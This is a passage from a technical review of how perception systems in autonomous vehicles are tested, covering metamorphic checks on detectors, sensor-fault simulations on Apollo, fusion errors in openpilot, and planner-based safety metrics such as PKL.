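Like most metamorphic tests, frame-to-frame checks can't reveal an object that the detector misses in both inputs. This limitation is worse for successive frames than for most edited images, because the two frames are so similar. Whatever makes the detector miss a person in one frame, such as dark clothing or an unusual posture, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Frame-to-frame checks therefore mostly find objects that the detector barely detects or barely misses.

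Late detections are a partial exception. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at a distance of 15 metres on an open road, that person must already have been visible for some time. A tester can trace the pedestrian back through the recording and count the frames without a box around them. This can reveal a miss that lasted several seconds, but only if the detector eventually finds the pedestrian.

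A check on class consistency also passes an object that has the same wrong class in every frame. If Uber's software had classified the woman as a vehicle throughout, the check would have found no error.

The tracker can hide a detector's errors from the test. If the detector finds a cyclist in frames 1, 2, 5 and 6, a tracker that bridges two missing frames will report the cyclist in all six. The tracker is supposed to do this during driving, but in testing the flicker rule has to run on the detector's output, before the tracker fills the gaps. Otherwise, a tester won't notice that the detector missed the cyclist in a third of the frames.

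A tracker that keeps a lost pedestrian for two extra frames may do the same with a false detection, which can make a brief error last long enough to affect planning. Many trackers prevent this by waiting for several detections before they start a track, but this delays their response to a real pedestrian who steps out suddenly. At 20 metres per second and ten frames a second, a vehicle travels 6 metres while the tracker waits for three more frames.

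## Whether violations lead to unsafe driving

The tests so far compare bounding boxes, but a vehicle can often drive safely when a box is missing or misplaced. Testers therefore disagree about which violations deserve attention.

One view is that every violation is a fault worth fixing. A detector doesn't control what the planning software does with its output, and the same detector may later be installed in a faster vehicle. If a few stray points can make the detector miss a parked car, similar points might make it miss a pedestrian. Zhou and Sun reasoned this way when they counted every obstacle that Apollo lost, however far it was from the vehicle's path.

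The other view is that only errors that change how the vehicle drives matter. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, criticise earlier tests, including those of Zhou and Sun and of MultiTest, for not showing how perception errors affect the rest of the system. A practical argument for this view is that people have to inspect violations, and retraining to fix them can do harm. For example, SORBET's retraining on sparse scans made detectors find fewer obstacles in ordinary scans.

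The argument for fixing every violation, including harmless ones, depends on why the detector lost the object. Non-maximum suppression can delete a car at any distance, so a harmless deletion far away suggests that dangerous ones could happen nearby. If the detector misses a car at 60 metres because the car returned only five lidar points, that is little evidence that it would miss one at 15 metres.

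### How the driving system absorbs or passes on an error

Several later stages can make up for a missed box. Apollo's tracker keeps an obstacle until the detector has missed it three times in a row, and its fusion step keeps an obstacle that at least one sensor still reports. However, according to *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, detection errors can carry over into the predicted paths of obstacles.

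Finally, distance can keep a missed detection from causing a collision. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs about 19 metres to stop. A pedestrian steps into the road, and the detector misses them for one second. If the pedestrian was 60 metres away, the vehicle has 45 metres left and stops easily. If the pedestrian was 30 metres away, the vehicle has only 15 metres left and hits them at 6.7 metres per second (24 km/h), even if it brakes immediately. A test on single frames would record the same violation in both cases.

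These protections work best against errors that are brief and affect one sensor. A tracker can't correct an error that is the same in every frame, and a second sensor doesn't help if glare has blinded both. A later stage can also turn a correct detection into a wrong decision, as Uber's software did when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

### Counting only boxes that leave the lane

Speth, Trien and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Oracles for Metamorphic Testing of Deep Learning LiDAR Point Cloud Object Detectors*, looked for a way to find the dangerous violations without driving the vehicle. They interviewed industry experts about defects and used their answers to derive seven transformations of lidar scans. This lets a manufacturer trace each test to a known problem, as industry safety standards call for. They ran half a million tests on five detection systems, using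 two datasets.

With the usual IoU comparison, about 48,000 tests failed. Speth and colleagues also used a "shift out of ego lane" check, which a test fails if a road user's box is in the ego vehicle's expected lane before the transformation but outside it afterwards. Such a shift could make the planner treat a blocked lane as free. Only 342 tests failed this check. A companion check detects boxes that move into the lane, which could make the vehicle brake unnecessarily.

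| Measure | Failed tests | Share of all tests | Inspection time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 48,000 | 9.6% | 4,000 hours |
| Shift out of ego lane | 342 | 0.07% | 29 hours |

The lane check failed about once for every 140 IoU failures. Assuming each failure takes five minutes to review, one person could review the lane-check failures in less than a week, compared with about two years for the IoU failures.

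The 342 aren't necessarily a subset of the 48,000. If a car 1.8 metres wide is near the edge of the lane and its bounding box moves 30 centimetres sideways, the IoU is 1.5/2.1, or 0.71. That passes a threshold of 0.7, but the shift may move the box across the lane line.

The lane check can also miss dangerous errors:

- If the detector places a car 30 metres ahead when it is really 20 metres ahead, the box stays in the lane, although the vehicle has a third less room to stop.
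- A pedestrian on the kerb isn't in the lane yet. In the Uber crash, the software placed the woman outside the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before the impact.
- If the vehicle is about to change lanes or swerve, the lane that matters may not be the expected one.
- A box that vanishes hasn't shifted anywhere, so a tester has to specify that a lost box counts as one that left the lane.

Speth and colleagues compared outputs without letting them steer a vehicle, so the figure of 342 also isn't a count of crashes avoided or caused. A box that leaves the lane for one frame may not affect the driving once the tracker has smoothed its position. The check is best used to decide which failures to inspect first, but it doesn't establish that the others are harmless.

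### Driving Apollo with faulty sensors

Tian and colleagues ran closed-loop tests. Their tool, FADE, corrupts the sensor data while Apollo drives in a simulator, and compares each drive with one in the same scenario with uncorrupted data.

FADE has 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. Some come from damage to the sensor, such as a cracked lens, a lidar knocked out of position or worn-out laser beams. Others come from the surroundings, such as mud on the lens, strong light or another car's lidar. FADE applies most faults one at a time, but combines those with a common cause. For example, a car's high beam can overexpose the camera and saturate the lidar at once.

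For each fault, Tian and colleagues generated 100 scenarios on motorways, city streets and junctions. A genetic algorithm searched for harmful settings of the fault, such as the size and position of the covered part of a lens. It favoured settings that brought Apollo closer to a collision or further from its fault-free path. They repeated the experiment ten times. The table gives the average number of safety violations for some of the faults.

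| Sensor | Fault | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Mist on the lens | 0.2 |
| Camera | Camera tilted | 0.6 |
| Camera | White balance shift | 9.4 |
| Camera | Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 |
| Camera | Overexposure | 28.1 |
| Camera | Broken lens | 34.2 |
| Lidar | Noise from faulty circuits | 51.0 |
| Lidar | Lost beams | 60.8 |
| Lidar | Rain, snow or mud on the sensor | 85.8 |
| Lidar | Lidar tilted | 95.0 |

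These figures appear to count scenarios out of 100. FADE attributes a violation to a fault in a scenario only if more than five of the settings it tested caused a violation.

Apollo relies on the lidar for distances, so fusion can make up for a damaged image much better than for a damaged scan. The contrast between a tilted camera and a tilted lidar fits this explanation. Tilting the lidar forward by one degree shifts the measured height of everything 40 metres ahead by 70 centimetres. This error is present in every scan, so the tracker has nothing to correct it with.

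Changes in white balance made Apollo misread traffic lights. When the image turned reddish, Apollo mistook a green light for red and stopped at the junction. When the image turned yellowish, Apollo mistook a yellow light for green and drove through. Testers who check only the boxes around obstacles would miss both errors.

A "safety violation" in FADE is any of four things: a collision, blocking another road user, speeding or running a red light, or failing to reach the destination. Tian and colleagues don't break the counts down by type or assess how severe the violations were, so the table doesn't show how often a tilted lidar made Apollo crash.

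The counts also depend on how strong the simulated faults are. In the same scenarios, an existing benchmark's version of misaligned sensors caused 52.5 violations, while FADE's version caused 95.9. Dirt and rain on the lidar alone caused 85.8 violations, but rain on both the lidar and the camera caused only 38.7. A second fault shouldn't make driving safer, so the two tests probably used different amounts of dirt and water. Like MetaOD's totals, the counts measure how easily a search can find harmful settings, and FADE found more violations than choosing settings at random did.

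### The fault-free drive as a source output

FADE's comparison is itself a metamorphic relation, although Tian and colleagues call it differential testing. The source input x is a scenario with healthy sensors, and the follow-up input T(x) is the same scenario with a fault added. If S(x) means that Apollo completes the drive without a safety violation, the relation is

S(x) ⇒ S(T(x)).

Two of FADE's four rules explicitly refer to the fault-free source drive. Apollo fails if it blocks a road user who moved freely in the source drive, or if it doesn't reach the destination it reached there. The relation applies only when the source drive was safe. Similarly, Chen, Cheung and Yiu originally built new tests only from tests that a program had passed.

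This relation allows any number of lost boxes as long as the driving stays safe, as the second view requires. Testers also don't have to specify the right path for every scenario. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) notes that it is hard to design relations that fully capture safe behaviour in changing traffic, but that imperfect relations can still be useful for testing.

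As with thick fog, though, the relation may not be valid for severe faults. If a plastic bag covers the camera, the best response may be to pull over and stop. FADE would count that as a violation because the vehicle didn't reach its destination.

A simulated drive can end differently for reasons unrelated to the fault, such as a delayed message, but this is a smaller concern here than in Zhou and Sun's test. If it happened often, drives with harmless faults would also have had violations. Mist on the lens, one such fault, led to only 0.2 violations on average, so this variation probably explains very few of the 95 for a tilted lidar.

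### Trials on a real vehicle

Tian and colleagues then recreated some of the violations with a real vehicle running Apollo 6.0. They covered parts of the lens with paper, scattered coloured confetti on it, tilted or moved the lidar, and shone a strong torch at both sensors. For each of these five faults, they picked ten cases that had caused a violation in simulation. They repeated the selection and the trials five times.

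| Fault | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens partly covered | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Dirt on the lens | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Lidar tilted | 70% | 82% | 90% |
| Lidar moved | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Strong light on both sensors | 80% | 92% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of simulated violations that recurred on the real vehicle. They show that the effects aren't just a product of the simulator, and few other perception tests check this. They don't measure how often a real vehicle with a dirty lens would fail, because every case had already failed in simulation. Tian and colleagues didn't report trials of cases that Apollo had handled safely in simulation, so it is unclear how many dangerous cases the simulator would miss.

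They also replaced the other road users with cardboard boxes for safety, and a box may be harder or easier to detect than a person. Checking this would require first driving the same course with clean sensors, and they describe no such control on the real vehicle.

### When fusion discards a correct detection

A vehicle can crash even when one of its sensors has detected the obstacle. *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Zhang et al., 2021) studies this problem in openpilot, a driver-assistance system that combines camera and radar data to follow the vehicle ahead. The paper's tool, FusED, searches for crashes in the CARLA simulator.

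They distinguish a fusion fault from a fusion error. A fusion fault happens at one moment, when the combined output is clearly further from the truth than one of the sensors was:

min_j dist(S_j, G) + ε < dist(F, G),

where S_j is the output of sensor j, F is the combined output, G is the true position and speed of the vehicle ahead, and ε is a tolerance. A fusion error is a crash that faulty fusion caused. Many faults never lead to a crash, for example when the system misjudges the distance to a car that is very far away.

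In one crash, a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres ahead. The radar reported an object at 3.9 metres, but the camera model's confidence that there was a vehicle ahead was only 13.5%. By default, openpilot ignores the radar when the camera model's confidence is 50% or less, unless the car is moving slowly and close to an obstacle. It therefore reported an empty road, and the car accelerated into the cyclist. In another crash, a car was blocking the road and the camera model's confidence was 49.9%, so falling just below the cut-off, which looks trivial in a detector test, was enough to cause a collision.

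To find out whether fusion caused a crash, Zhong and colleagues replay the last 2.5 seconds with a "best-sensor" method that always picks the output closest to the ground truth. If the car no longer crashes, they attribute the crash to fusion. The method works well for diagnosis, but a real car couldn't use it because it doesn't have access to the ground truth.

The replay is meaningful only if the simulation is repeatable. Zhong and colleagues removed the random delays between openpilot and the simulator, then reran 100 crashes and 100 safe drives without changing anything else. All 200 ended the same way. Zhou and Sun's study and SORBET's results for Apollo lack this control.

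FusED found more than 150 fusion errors. Zhong and colleagues then tried a revised fusion method that uses the radar more and keeps track of vehicles moving towards the car's lane.

| Road | Original fusion method | Distinct fusion errors | Crashes avoided by the revised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight local road | openpilot's default | 52 | 43 |
| Straight local road | Kalman filter | 26 | 14 |
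| Curved motorway | openpilot's default | 78 | 67 |
| Curved motorway | Kalman filter | 26 | 13 |

The revised method avoided 75% of these crashes without changing the detectors. But Zhong and colleagues tested it only on drives that had ended in a crash, so they don't know whether it would cause new crashes or needless braking in drives that had been safe.

The results are mixed on whether faults predict crashes. A search that favoured scenarios with many fusion faults found 23% to 65% more fusion errors than the best search that ignored these faults. But in one of the four settings, safe drives had about as many fusion faults as drives that ended in fusion errors, so where and when the faults occurred must have mattered more than their number.

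### From weak perception to collisions in Apollo

*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* presents SimsV, a tool that traces how perception errors affect driving. Pham, Yang and Yang, who also built SORBET, used SimsV to test Apollo 7.0 in a simulator.

SimsV adds, removes, swaps, moves or rotates pedestrians and vehicles, or changes their speed. It keeps a new scene if Apollo misses more obstacles in it, or if the scene activates parts of the networks that the previous one didn't. Apollo drives each scene for five seconds. SimsV can count the errors without a metamorphic relation because the simulator provides the position of every object.

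Using fused camera and lidar data, Apollo detected a car in 80% of frames in the median round, but a pedestrian in only 30%. The median recall was 0.6, so in half the rounds Apollo missed at least four in ten obstacles. (The paper gives six in ten, apparently by mistake.) These figures probably understate how well Apollo can detect obstacles on a real road, since the simulator couldn't provide radar data and the scenes were selected to be difficult.

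Pham and colleagues then chose the most worrying of the 1,200 rounds, based on how many obstacles Apollo had got wrong and how close those obstacles were to its path, and let them run for 45 seconds. They report 11 rounds with bad outcomes but describe 13 outcomes: eight collisions, one unnecessary stop and four drives that ended in the wrong place. Some rounds may appear twice.

Eleven in 1,200 is 0.9%, but this isn't a crash rate. Most rounds ended after five seconds, too soon for many of the errors to have consequences, and the scenes weren't a sample of ordinary traffic.

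The individual cases are more informative. In the collision with the pedestrian it lost for a few frames, Apollo had detected the person in only 45% of frames over four seconds. Detection became reliable half a second before the collision, too late to stop. In another case, Apollo hit a deer that it never detected. When Pham and colleagues replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, Apollo didn't crash, which is good evidence that perception caused the collision with the deer.

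Other crashes required more than one failure. Apollo's planner is designed to plan a path around a pedestrian detected more than 15 metres away, and to stop for one who appears on its path at closer range. If the detector finds the pedestrian late, the planner has already chosen a path that passes too close. In some drives Apollo then followed the pedestrian instead of waiting, and ended up in the wrong lane or against the kerb. Either a better detector or a more cautious planner would have prevented this.

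### Measuring how much an error matters to the planner

Closed-loop tests take a lot of computing time, so researchers have looked for ways to weight detection errors by their likely effect on driving. *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) compares two such measures.

Planning KL divergence (PKL), which Philion and colleagues proposed in 2020, runs a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Each time, the planner returns a probability for every position the vehicle might occupy over the next few seconds. PKL measures how different the two sets of probabilities are:

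PKL = Σ_t Σ_i p_t(i) log(p_t(i) / q_t(i)),

where p_t(i) is the probability of being at position i at time t given the true objects, and q_t(i) is the same given the detections. It is 0 if the plans are identical. As a simplified example with one time step, suppose the planner would stop with a probability of 90% if it knew about a pedestrian, but only 10% with the detector's output. PKL is then 0.9 × log 9 − 0.1 × log 9, or about 1.8. If the detector missed a parked car that made no difference to the plan, PKL would stay at 0.

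The object criticality model needs no planner. It gives each object three scores between 0 and 1, for how close it is, whether its path crosses the vehicle's, and how soon they would collide. A weighted sum of these scores becomes the object's weight in recall and precision. Suppose a scene has one car with a weight of 1 and three with a weight of 0.1, and the detector misses one car. Ordinary recall is 75% whichever car it misses. Weighted recall is 0.3/1.3, or 23%, if it misses the car with a weight of 1, and 1.2/1.3, or 92%, if it misses one of the others.

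Rønnestad and colleagues calculated PKL and the criticality score for nuScenes scenes, using the detectors' real output and then adding false cars or deleting real ones. The table shows a scene in which the ego vehicle turns right while two cars cross in front of it. Lower is better for PKL, while higher is better for the criticality score, which combines weighted precision and recall.

| Detections | PKL, PointPillars | PKL, SSN | Criticality score, PointPillars | Criticality score, SSN |
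|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.68 | 3.67 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| One false car added nearby | 20.74 | 5.17 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Nearest car removed | 4.50 | 3.31 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The measures disagree about which detector is better in the unchanged scene. PKL improved slightly when Rønnestad and colleagues deleted the nearest car from SSN's output, probably because this error partly cancelled another. A planner can choose a good path based on incorrect detections, and PKL would still give those detections a good score.

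Across all the scenes, the correlation between the two measures ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6. It was highest when cars were missing from scenes with at most four cars. Both measures got worse on average as Rønnestad and colleagues added more errors near the vehicle, so both respond to danger to some extent. But the study didn't measure any driving, so it can't show which measure better predicts a crash.

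Either measure could rank metamorphic violations without labels. The tester would compare the planner's output on D(x) and D(T(x)), or weight each lost box by its criticality in D(x). Either method would give more weight than the lane check does to a pedestrian about to step off the kerb.

### What would connect a violation rate to a crash rate

For one kind of disturbance, such as stray lidar points, the expected number of crashes per kilometre is roughly

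(disturbances per kilometre) × (chance that one causes a detection error) × (chance that the error causes a crash).

Metamorphic tests estimate the middle term if their disturbances are as strong as real ones. Estimating the first term requires recordings of ordinary driving. The last term depends on the tracker, the planner, the speed and the traffic, so two vehicles with the same detector and the same violation rate could have very different crash rates.

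The most direct test would be to measure many detectors' violation rates on recorded data, run each detector in the same driving system on the same representative set of simulated routes, and check whether detectors with more violations lead to more crashes. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, ran a similar test using ordinary accuracy scores. With 16 detectors in a full driving system in CARLA, they found that the nuScenes detection score predicted driving performance better than average precision did. They also warn against relying only on planner-based measures such as PKL. They didn't measure violation rates, which can be low even for an inaccurate detector.

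Research on networks that drive directly from sensor data gives more reason for caution. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two such networks with the same prediction error on recorded data could differ dramatically in how well they drove. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found an even weaker correlation between results on recorded data and driving performance in simulation than earlier studies had. A measure based on the network's uncertainty improved the correlation by over 13%. A detector is only one part of a driving system, so its errors could be even less closely linked to how well the system drives.

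Yang (2022), in *Simulation Based Perception Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared Apollo's perception errors at simulated junctions between drives that crashed and drives that didn't. The average error in an obstacle's distance along the road was 0.82 in crashes and 0.65 in normal drives, presumably in metres. The difference is about as large as the reported standard deviations, 0.12 and 0.20, and the thesis doesn't establish that the errors caused the crashes.

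No published study appears to have linked a metamorphic violation rate to a crash rate, in simulation or on the road. Real driving is unlikely to produce enough crash data to establish such a link soon. Zhong and colleagues cite an estimate that a system would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that it is 20% safer than an average human driver.

A smaller experiment is feasible with existing tools. A tester could have Apollo drive each of a set of ordinary simulated routes twice, once with Zhou and Sun's random points added to every lidar scan and once without. If the tester used FusED's method to remove random delays, any difference between the two drives would come from the added points. Counting the lost obstacles and the crashes would give the chance that a violation of this kind causes a crash, at least for that version of Apollo in that simulator.
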